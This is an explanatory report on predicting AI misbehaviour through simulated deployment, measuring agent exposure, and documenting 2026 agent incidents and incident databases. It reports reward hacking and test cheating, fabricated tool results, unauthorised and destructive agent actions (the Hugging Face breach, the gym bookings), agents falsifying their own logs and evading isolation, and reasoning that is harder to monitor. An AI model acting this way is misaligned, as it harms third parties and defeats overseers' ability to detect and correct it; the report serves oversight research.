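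By the paper's figures, the simulation predicted that a rate would change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 cases, and it got the direction right in 10 of those. This is probably the most useful measure of how far to trust a warning, because a company deciding on a release knows which changes the simulation predicts to be large but not which rates will actually change a lot. However, 12 cases is a small sample.

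The table shows selected rates for GPT-5.4 per 100,000 replies. The first four forecasts were good or at least in the right direction, and the last four were poor.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of a tool | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
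| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning says is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's clearest success was predicting that false statements about tools would triple. But it failed to predict that replies encouraging emotional reliance would become two and a half times as common.

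### No better overall than assuming no change

The team's main hypothesis was that the simulation would predict rates more accurately than a rule that takes much less work: assume every rate stays where it was under the previous model. The results did not support this. The simulation came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse.

The score measures how surprising the observed count would be if the forecast were true. For a forecast rate p, and K flagged replies out of N, it is

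−[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] ÷ N

and a lower score is better. The simulation lost most to the no-change rule on fabricated facts, which are common and whose rate had barely moved. It won back almost as much with its forecast about tools, but calculator hacking then put it behind.

OpenAI's announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that the forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. The no-change rule had about the same median error for GPT-5.4, according to the rates in the paper. Most kinds of misbehaviour do not change much from one model to the next, so a forecast can be close to the true rate without giving the company new information.

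OpenAI points out that the simulation beat the no-change rule in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favours the simulation because it leaves out the cases in which the no-change rule works well. The simulation came closer in only three of the other nine categories. Still, a company deciding whether to release a model mainly needs warnings of change, which the no-change rule can never give. The simulation can provide them, though it also produces some false alarms.

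The simulation's advantage over adversarial prompts in predicting exact rates is also uncertain. In the blind comparison, the simulation scored better in eight of nine categories. After seeing the outcomes, the team corrected an error that had weakened the adversarial-prompt estimates, and the simulation's lead shrank to six of nine. The team reported the correction and said the result should no longer count as confirmatory. It also found and corrected a miscopied GPT-5.2 rate that had favoured the simulation over the no-change rule.

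### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser tool to do a calculation and behaves as though it had searched the web. The arithmetic may be right, but a user could think the answer came from a source the model never looked up. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn a high score in training by doing something other than what its developers wanted. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. When OpenAI later simulated that release, its automated audit found the behaviour, so the method would have revealed it before the model was deployed.

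The forecast for GPT-5.4 was much less accurate. It implied that calculator hacking would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate rose to 35.2, 21 times the forecast.

Errors like this can arise because users send the new model different messages, or because the simulation does not reproduce the model's real working conditions. To separate these causes, the team had GPT-5.4 reply again to conversations from its own real traffic. This removed the difference in messages, so any remaining gap between the simulated and real rates had to come from the simulation or from chance. This gap accounted for most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. When the team kept the simulation the same and switched between GPT-5.2's conversations and GPT-5.4's, no rate changed by more than a factor of about 2.5.

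Williams and colleagues suspect that the main problem was software. They had generated the simulated replies with a different system from the one that runs ChatGPT, and say they have since fixed this. If they are right, that is encouraging, because a company can repair its own software more easily than it can predict what people will ask.

Later results suggest that the repair has helped, but not everywhere. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports the same kind of test for GPT-5.5. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content, where most errors were consistent with chance, and a factor of 1.5 for deception and similar misbehaviour, where several errors were too large to be chance. The card also reports no calculator hacking in the simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of that release. Given the earlier 21-fold underestimate, that result needs to be confirmed with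 real traffic.

OpenAI also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but it did not check them against real use because it had since changed the simulation too much for a fair comparison. It says it will make such checks a priority for future system cards. To test its forecasts, a company has to keep the old procedure running until the outcomes are in, even if it has already built a better one.

Some of the changes OpenAI forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol could also be due to chance. OpenAI expected about 40% more disallowed sexual content than with GPT-5.5 and about 40% fewer bad replies on mental health. It called a change significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large no more than 10% of the time, and it did not adjust for testing many categories. With 20 categories, as many as two could pass that threshold even if nothing had changed.

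### Whether the model can tell that it is a test

Another advantage of real conversations over written tests is that they do not look like tests. OpenAI writes that models' awareness of being tested (evaluation awareness) has already influenced the results of some alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. The team therefore measured this awareness in three ways with GPT-5.2.

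| Measure | Real traffic | Simulated traffic | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test by a model asked directly | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning says that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning about how it is being graded or overseen | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

For the first measure, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each conversation and judged whether it came from a test or from real use. This shows whether a model can recognise a test when asked, but not whether it considers the possibility unprompted. The copy relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". It mistook 5% of real conversations for tests, largely ones in which people were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

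The other two measures come from the model's own reasoning and are more relevant to whether test results predict real behaviour. In some alignment tests, GPT-5.2 reasoned about its graders in most samples, and another model judged that this often affected its decisions. A good result on such a test is therefore weak evidence of how the model will behave with real users. This reasoning was rare in both simulated traffic and real use.

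In simulated traffic, GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested even less often than in real traffic. A possible reason, given in a reply in an online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, is that models sometimes suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly. This happens less often in a simulation that does not fully reproduce the tools. If so, the rate is low partly because the simulation leaves out some of the problems that occur in real use.

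Newer models still detect conventional tests. According to the news site Forkast, the research organisation Apollo Research found that 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol included a statement that the model was in an alignment test, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The drop could mean that the newer model detects tests less often, or only that its output mentions them less often.

### Rates that move within one release

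OpenAI could probably collect 700,000 conversations within a day of a release. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users produces enough data almost at once to measure anything that happens a few times in 100,000 replies, whereas Waymo needs years of driving to measure serious injuries. It is harder to tell whether one day, or even two weeks, is typical.

The team tracked the weekly rates of misbehaviour for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. In the median category, the rate varied more while a single model was deployed than it changed from one model to the next. The difference between models was greater only in the categories with the largest changes.

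This may be because people ask different things at different times of year, when the news changes, or when ChatGPT gains a new tool. OpenAI also adjusts the system prompt and other settings after a release, so GPT-5.2 may behave differently in January than in December. The team could not separate these effects.

Some of the variation must also be due to chance. The 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2 cover about seven weeks, or roughly 27,000 a week if they were spread evenly. A kind of misbehaviour that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies would then appear about three times a week, and its measured rate could easily double or halve from one week to the next with no change in the model or its users.

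For GPT-5.4, the team decided in advance to measure from the 7th to the 21st day after release. This gives a result within three weeks, but the result describes only those two weeks. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 also warned that its estimates reflect a particular point in time. A lower rate of misbehaviour in a new model's first month is therefore weak evidence that the model is safer than the old one. The evidence would be stronger if both models had replied to the same messages, because the difference could not then be due to a change in what users ask. OpenAI now makes this comparison in its simulations. For real traffic, a company would have to keep measuring for the whole life of the model and record every change to the system prompt to tell which changes affected the rate.

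### Simulating the tools of a coding agent

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots. A coding agent may use its tools hundreds of times in one task to read files, run programs or send network requests, and each result depends on the state of other systems at that moment. OpenAI can't easily recreate that state. It also can't let an unreleased model act on live systems, because the model might do the damage that the test is meant to predict.

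The team used another language model to simulate the tools for about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex. When the new model issued a command, the simulator wrote the result that the command would probably have produced. The simulator could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past commands and their results, and read-only versions of network services.

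To test whether the simulation was realistic, the team showed a judge, also a language model, a task's real ending and a simulated one, and asked which was real. Without the extra information, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the judge was wrong 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. But the team had refined the simulator's instructions over eight rounds against this kind of judge, and the simulator and judge both ran on GPT-5.4. In the later test for GPT-5.6 Sol, which used that model as the judge, the error rate was 42%.

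When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.4 on its own past tasks, the rates of misbehaviour were about the same as in real use, just within the margins of error. In simulations, GPT-5.6 Sol took serious unauthorised actions, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking, more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI says it saw increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' use of the model.

OpenAI has continued to use the method. *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the analyst firm Futurum Group, describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. These results all come from tasks set by OpenAI's staff. The company warns that its customers use the agents differently, so the results are a better guide to the risk inside OpenAI than outside it.

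### Failures that the forecasts would miss

A simulation can reveal only failures that occur in the conversations it replays. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including one. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. It suggests oversampling risky conversations and correcting for this afterwards. Oversampling would not reveal a failure that depends on a new tool, because no old conversation would involve that tool.

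New kinds of misbehaviour must be even more common before the audit is likely to find them. The team calculated that its audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic would probably detect any new kind that occurred in at least one in 35,000 replies. The audit found no new kinds. The calculation assumes that the audit catches every behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample, but the only evidence for this is that the audit found calculator hacking in retrospect. If 800 million users each received one reply a week, a behaviour slightly rarer than the one-in-35,000 threshold could still appear in more than 20,000 of them.

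The simulation also covers only one reply at a time. In early experiments, the team found no meaningful improvement from longer exchanges. But those experiments concerned rates of misbehaviour in single replies, not harms such as dependence that build up over many conversations.

The check against real traffic cannot reveal a grader's mistakes, because OpenAI uses the same graders before and after release. If a grader misses half of all cases both times, the forecast can match the measured rate while the true rate is twice as high. OpenAI acknowledges that the grader is wrong in a relatively large share of the cases it flags as fabricated facts, one of the most common categories in the table.

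Several categories also depend on reading the model's reasoning. For example, the grader for fabricated facts looks for cases where the reasoning indicates that a statement is untrue but the reply presents it as true. If a future model stops writing such indications in its reasoning, the forecast and the measured rate will both fall, even if the model deceives users just as often.

There are early signs that models may be becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI tests whether models can alter their written reasoning when told to, for instance by avoiding certain words, since a model that can do so might also be able to hide its intentions. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 1.3% of cases with long reasoning, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. This is still rare, but OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a monitor is less able to infer what the model is doing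 from its reasoning and actions.

### Can outsiders make the same forecasts?

OpenAI's conversations are private, so other researchers cannot replay them. The closest public substitute is WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI gathered them by offering free access to OpenAI's models to people who agreed to have their chats published.

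The OpenAI team had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 reply to 100,000 WildChat conversations and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real ChatGPT use. The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, against 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's own recent data. They were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The advantage over guessing is real but small, given that the conversations were two to three years old.

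In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models and found that 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a common problem from a very rare one, but not to tell whether a new model is slightly worse than the last. WildChat's old conversations also brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, so old data can reveal a new fault.

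Outsiders usually cannot see a model's full reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error for deception and similar misbehaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for one category, presenting uncertain information as certain, roughly tripled.

Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger in the six categories most relevant to agents than in the other categories. These six include calculator hacking, false statements about tools and false claims to have finished a task. The 37-fold figure is hard to reconcile with an average error of 3.6 times across eight categories that include these six, so a few extreme misses probably account for most of it. Larger errors in these categories are still plausible, because about two thirds of the WildChat conversations in the sample had no more than two user messages, and few involve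 tools. The test also used ChatGPT traffic, which has far fewer agent tasks than Codex, so the size of the errors for a true coding agent is unknown.

Other researchers have found further problems with WildChat. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) calls it probably the best public dataset of its kind but notes that heavy users dominate it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports large groups of nearly identical prompts sent by automated programs, such as image-generation bots, and keeps at most five prompts with the same opening. A later, larger edition of WildChat has huge spikes in daily traffic, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) avoids most of them by using only conversations from before September 2024. That paper also treats results about individual users with caution, because WildChat identifies people only by a scrambled form of their internet address. The other large public collection,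 LMSYS-Chat-1M, has no user identifiers or dates (*RAW*, 2026), so researchers cannot use it to follow a trend or count affected users.

Sheahan and Carroll used WildChat, a public dataset, to compare models from different companies. They gave 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models also appeared in results from Petri, an automated testing tool developed by Anthropic, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of 55 pairs. The close agreement is surprising because Petri stages long, high-stakes scenarios, while WildChat contains ordinary chats. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may mostly reflect common faults like poor instruction following, in which case the agreement is little evidence about rare and serious ones. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. They got almost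 the same ranking with a different judge, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

No independent team appears to have replicated or challenged the main results since June 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the 92% success rate for the direction of large changes but omits that the forecasts failed to beat the no-change rule. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports what OpenAI found with the method and says the method shows "in theory" how a model will act in real use. OpenAI registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts publicly, so anyone can check what it predicted, but outsiders have only OpenAI's own count of the rates that followed.

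## AI agents and the delay before their unsafe actions are found

A chatbot affects the world only through the people who read its replies, so a company can begin to judge it by reading those replies. An AI agent also edits files, sends messages and makes payments, sometimes taking hundreds of steps before anyone looks at the result. Australia's cyber security agency (ASD, 2026) describes a small case that ABC News reported in August 2026. An AI assistant changed a gym's booking system without approval to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal.

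An agent can harm people outside the conversation, such as the customer who lost a place, and they cannot rate it. User ratings are therefore even weaker evidence of safety for an agent than for a chatbot. Reviewing the agent's actions one by one also has limits, because deleting a file may be routine or very damaging, depending on what the user asked for an hour earlier and whether a copy exists. To judge an agent, a reviewer needs to see the whole task and know something about what happened on the systems it touched, which often belong to somebody else.

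### Per task, per action or per hour

Agents also have no obvious unit of exposure. Suppose a company replaces its agent with a new version, and each version carries out 10,000 tasks in a month. The new version takes five times as many actions and twice as many hours, and users more often let it work without asking for approval. Reviewers find 20 unsafe actions by the old version and 40 by the new one, all in tasks where the agent did not have to ask for approval.

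| Denominator | Old version | New version | Change in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks (10,000 and 10,000) | 2 per 1,000 | 4 per 1,000 | Doubled |
| Actions (200,000 and 1,000,000) | 10 per 100,000 | 4 per 100,000 | Down 60% |
| Hours of work (1,000 and 2,000) | 20 per 1,000 | 20 per 1,000 | None |
| Tasks without approval (2,000 and 5,000) | 10 per 1,000 | 8 per 1,000 | Down 20% |

The company could truthfully announce any of these results. The rate per task is usually the fairest way to compare two versions, because users want finished tasks and a person doing the same task can serve as the baseline. But it misleads if users give the new version harder tasks. An agent looks safer per action if it takes needless steps, and safer per hour if it works slowly. Hours are also ambiguous when an agent starts several helpers that work at the same time.

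The last row instead measures how dangerous it is to let the agent work alone. It suggests that the new version is slightly safer when users allow this, and that much of the rise in unsafe actions came from users allowing it more often. Publishing only the rate per task would hide this, so companies should publish the counts behind several denominators.

### How much freedom users give Claude

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some of these denominators from real use in late 2025 and early 2026. It covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as editing a file) that other companies' agents made through Anthropic's API.

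Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median is about 45 seconds. But the longest 0.1% of runs grew from under 25 minutes in the autumn to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell somewhat. A 45-minute run lasts as long as 60 median ones, so the median is a poor guide to the runs in which an agent has the most time to go wrong.

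By default, Claude Code users must approve each action it takes. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turn this requirement off entirely in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of runs compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed.

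This is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of how well people guard against unsafe actions. A longer run gives the user more time to interrupt, and Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). In another 17%, they interrupted because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. None of the five most common reasons was specifically to prevent damage, although some of the corrections may have done so.

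On the API, 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude assigned these labels, and Anthropic's manual checks found that it sometimes labelled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so the true share is probably lower than 73%.

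The 0.8% figure measures exposure to harm, because it counts all irreversible actions and most of those are exactly what the user wanted. It would be a useful denominator for a rate of harm. If an agent makes a million tool calls, of which 8,000 are irreversible and eight of those are harmful emails or payments, the rate is eight in a million for all calls and one in 1,000 for irreversible ones. The second rate is closer to what a customer needs to know before letting the agent send anything.

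Anthropic cannot calculate a rate per task for its API customers because it cannot reliably tell which calls belong to the same session. Its sample also gives more weight to long tasks. If a sample contained one coding task with 100 calls and ten restaurant bookings with ten calls each, coding would account for half of the calls but one eleventh of the tasks. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls in the study, so its share of tasks may well be smaller.

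Anthropic can't see everything that happens around a call either. It may not know whether a customer's staff review the agent's work afterwards, or whether a cryptocurrency trade is real or simulated. Many of the riskiest-looking actions seem to be security tests. The analysis also drops very small groups of actions to protect privacy, so a dangerous action that only one customer's agent takes would not appear in the results.

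In a more recent Anthropic report, which covers about 235,000 people up to April 2026, the average Claude Code user spent 20 hours a week using the tool. If all of them used it that much, they would total 4.7 million hours a week, and an accident that happens once in a million hours would happen about five times a week. These are the users' hours, however, and the agent may have worked for only a fraction of them, or several agents may have worked at once.

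### Counting tools from the outside

Outsiders can learn something about exposure without access to company logs. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) collected 177,436 tools that developers published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. Merlin Stein works at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. The study distinguishes tools for reading data or reasoning from action tools, which make changes such as editing files or transferring money.

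Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the sixteen months. General-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent operate a web browser, rose from 41% to 50%. These are harder to monitor than a tool with an obvious risk, such as one that only transfers cryptocurrency, because an agent can use a browser for almost anything and a regulator cannot tell from the tool's name what the agent did with it.

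Much of the gap between the 65% figure and Anthropic's finding that 0.8% of actions are irreversible comes from different definitions. Stein's study counts editing a file as an action, and a programmer can normally undo an edit. The study also counts installations rather than individual actions, and treats each installation of a package as one use of every tool in it. A package with nineteen tools for editing and one for reading therefore counts as 95% action, even if agents only use it to read.

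Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the 19,388 packages, and the data leave out companies' private tools, so the study gives a lower bound on what agents can do. It is more useful for spotting trends. Packages that can make payments grew about 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, but published tools of all kinds grew about 36-fold, so the increase does not show a shift toward payments.

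Stein warns that the method will stop working if agents begin to build their own tools as they need them, because nobody will publish or download those tools. The share of new packages that showed signs of help from an AI coding agent already rose from 6% to 62% in about a year.

### The incidents of 2026, date by date

Neither study counts unsafe actions, and the public evidence on them consists mostly of individual incidents. The best documented happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills.

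The table gives the main dates for that breach and for other incidents of the year. The OpenAI dates come mainly from the company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Fortune (2026) gives August 5 as the date of OpenAI's first public talk about how the agents had worked together. The Anthropic dates come from Anadolu Agency, and the dates for AISI's own test come from Out-Law, a legal news service. Dashes mark missing dates.

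| Incident | Setting | Unsafe action | Discovery | Notice to those affected | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models break into three organisations | Testing | From April | By July 30 | – | July 30 |
| OpenAI agents reach the internet without permission | Training | By May 26 | About May 26, by an OpenAI team | – | August 5 |
| OpenAI agents take over an internal server | Testing | From June 26 | June 27 and July 5, by OpenAI's monitoring | July 6, to the software's maker | August |
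| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Testing | July 11–13 | By July 13, by Hugging Face; July 20, by OpenAI | July 20 | July 16, by Hugging Face; July 21, by OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents break into more of OpenAI's systems | Testing | July 19 | July 19, by OpenAI's monitoring | OpenAI's own systems | August 5 |
| AISI's agent tries to get malicious code into a public software project | Testing | – | By the project's maintainer | – | August |
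| Assistant alters a gym's bookings | Released use | – | – | – | August 10, by ABC News |

The people targeted by an agent's unsafe actions were often the quickest to notice them. AISI's agent failed because the software project's maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company detected the intrusion itself. The company reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

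On July 17, the day after that disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected, not yet knowing that its own agents were the intruders. It found the first evidence of this on July 20, nine days after the main break-in began, while following up an alert about its own systems. Sources cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* also say that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat.

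Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out that OpenAI had received earlier warnings. One of its teams saw agents reaching the internet around May 26. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to the hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop the test. On July 5 responders shut down a server after finding that agents had taken it over. The tests resumed on July 7, and the activity that led to the Hugging Face breach began the next day.

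These dates show how much the detection lag depends on who has to notice the problem. OpenAI's lag in May was probably short if measured to the first employee who saw something. But OpenAI reported that in early July, about six weeks after a team had observed the agents communicating with one another, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not appreciate that this was happening. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. A company that wants to measure its lag honestly should record both when the first alert came and when somebody with the authority to stop the agents understood it.

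In Anthropic's case, at least three months passed between the earliest breach and publication. Lags across the industry are probably longer than the table suggests, because it includes only incidents that have been found. If an agent took an unsafe action in April that nobody has noticed yet, the lag for that action is already longer than most of those listed, but the average leaves it out. A company could avoid this bias by planting harmless imitations of unsafe actions in its own systems and timing how long its staff take to find them.

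Only the gym booking involved a released product. The OpenAI models in the Hugging Face breach ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have, and the one that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI says the guardrails in its released products would have detected the unsafe activity. The breach is therefore poor evidence of how often released agents act this way, but better evidence of how long a well-funded developer can take to notice unsafe actions, even on its own computers, where it controls what is recorded.

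### Searching old logs

The July breach prompted OpenAI to review its agents' earlier behaviour. On July 28, OpenAI (2026) reported that its agents had used other people's accounts on four outside services during the breach, and a few more accounts in other tests. The August report traced unauthorised behaviour back to May. Axios notes that in the weeks after the breach, Anthropic and Meta also said their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

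Until then, the public record contained almost no breaches by AI agents, but this was weak evidence that few had occurred. If a company's agents cause five breaches and each has a 10% chance of being noticed, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that the company notices none of them. If a thorough search of the logs raises the chance of finding each breach to 80%, the chance of missing all five drops to 0.03% (0.2⁵).

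The burst of disclosures in the summer of 2026 came after companies had begun to look for unsafe actions, so it does not show that agents suddenly became more dangerous. To measure a trend, companies would need to count incidents by the date the agent acted and search every month's logs with the same method.

Such a search is possible only if the right records still exist. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. The company managed this because it could match the agents' own logs, from an outside service they had used, against its platform's logs. Either set alone would have been less informative, because the agents' logs show what they attempted and the platform's logs show what changed.

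A usable record includes every tool call and its result, the exact time, the model version and the permissions in force. Each agent needs its own identity in the log, and a session number should link its actions. Anthropic lacks such session numbers for its API customers. Companies must also keep the log for longer than it takes to discover unsafe actions. If a company deletes its records after 30 days, nobody can search them in July for a breach that happened in April. Keeping records longer means storing more of what customers do, including private material, so a company might keep full records only for agents that can take irreversible actions.

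Agents must not be able to alter the log of their actions, so it should be kept on a system they cannot reach. In the Hugging Face breach, some agents tried to falsify the record of their own behaviour, and investigators found successfully faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. All the cases they found were small experiments that were easy to spot, but better forgeries would be harder to find.

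### What the outside investigators could establish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

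Here too, the rate depends heavily on the denominator. The 700 attackers were 58% of the agents that took part in the exchange, but at most about 3.5% of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched in these tests. Because the agents recruited one another, their attacks were also much closer to one event than to 700 independent failures.

In the first public account, on July 21, OpenAI wrote that its models broke into Hugging Face to obtain the solutions to the test. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues found instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Many recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway.

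Unusually, the team could estimate its recall, or how much of the relevant activity it had captured. This was possible only because the messages formed a second record of the same events. The team drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one in its roughly 1,300 transcripts. It concluded that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts contained a bit more than 90% of the activity.

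The team used about $400,000 worth of computing, or some $300 per transcript, which OpenAI provided for free. At that rate, examining 20,000 agents would cost around $6 million. AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did most of the reading. Wijk and colleagues say that these agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and that others probably remain. A simple text search had selected most of the transcripts beforehand, which works well when investigators know what to look for but would miss an unfamiliar kind of incident.

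OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry, which covered June 26 to July 13 and so left out both the first signs in May and the later break-in at OpenAI. Almost all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. The team did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The inquiry therefore provides no outside confirmation that the guardrails in released products would have caught the agents. The team also had no access to the prototype that led the attack.

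OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, though the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. They also admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their wording, but they stand by their findings. The Decoder reports that METR would like future investigations to trace such behaviour to its causes in training, which could take weeks or months.

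An inquiry of this kind also cannot begin until somebody discloses the incident. In September 2026 Reuters revealed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year. Nolan (2026) writes that OpenAI confirmed this only after the Reuters story, although unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks. Whatever the law required, the public learned of the hijacking later than it could have, because for those weeks it had been detected but not disclosed.

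## Public databases of AI incidents

The public learned that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki only because Reuters reported it. Researchers without access to company logs usually depend on such reports. Three projects gather and sort them: the AI Incident Database, a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and a tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Their totals can rise for several reasons besides an increase in harm from AI, though journalists sometimes cite them as a sign of such an increase.

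### What each project collects

The AI Incident Database (AIID) belongs to the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative. It covers "harms or near harms" that AI systems have caused in the real world. Anyone can submit a report, and editors group all reports of the same event under one incident number. Most reports are news articles, but four of the five on the home page in mid-November 2026 were notices from the organisations involved, including a Japanese city whose driverless bus had hit a stone wall.

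The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards relies entirely on news articles, which the OECD does not independently verify. Language models sort about 1,000 AI-related news events a day, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. An incident is an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms.

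The definition of a hazard is broad enough to include speeches. The OECD's monitor, *AIM*, showed nine entries dated December 2, 2026. Six were hazards, and five of those were warnings from public figures or agencies, including one from Elon Musk that AI could wipe out humanity. Old stories can also appear as new entries, because the software adds articles to an event for only four days and is likely to treat later coverage as a separate event. One of the nine entries concerned Anthropic's 2025 settlement of $1.5 billion over pirated books.

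MIT's tracker uses a language model to classify the AIID's reports by cause, type of risk, severity and risk level under EU law, and collects no cases of its own. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently classified ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The best model matched or exceeded the experts' level of agreement on every classification scheme, but only after the team had revised the model's instructions using the same ten incidents. MIT plans a larger test. For now, trends in severe incidents are less reliable than trends in all incidents, because even experts often disagree about which incidents are severe.

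### Counts and trends

The AIID's numbering reached 1828 in mid-November 2026. Its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, publishes a roundup of new entries every three months. The table uses the roundups from November 2025 and February, May and August 2026, and the last row uses the AIID home page.

| Period | Incident numbers | New entries |
|---|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 1153–1253 | 101 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 1254–1361 | 108 |
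| February to April 2026 | 1362–1470 | 109 |
| May to July 2026 | 1471–1618 | 148 |
| August to mid-November 2026 | 1619–1828 | About 210 |

Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, writes that incident reports in the AI Incident Database (AIID) rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024 and passed the 2024 total by October 2025. Yearly totals keep changing after the year ends because editors continue to add incidents to past years, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025).

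The table counts incidents by the date editors added them, which can be long after the harm. The 2026 batches include a wrongful arrest from 2021. Alice Carrier, whose mother sued OpenAI, died in July 2025, and editors added her death about a year later as Incident 1535.

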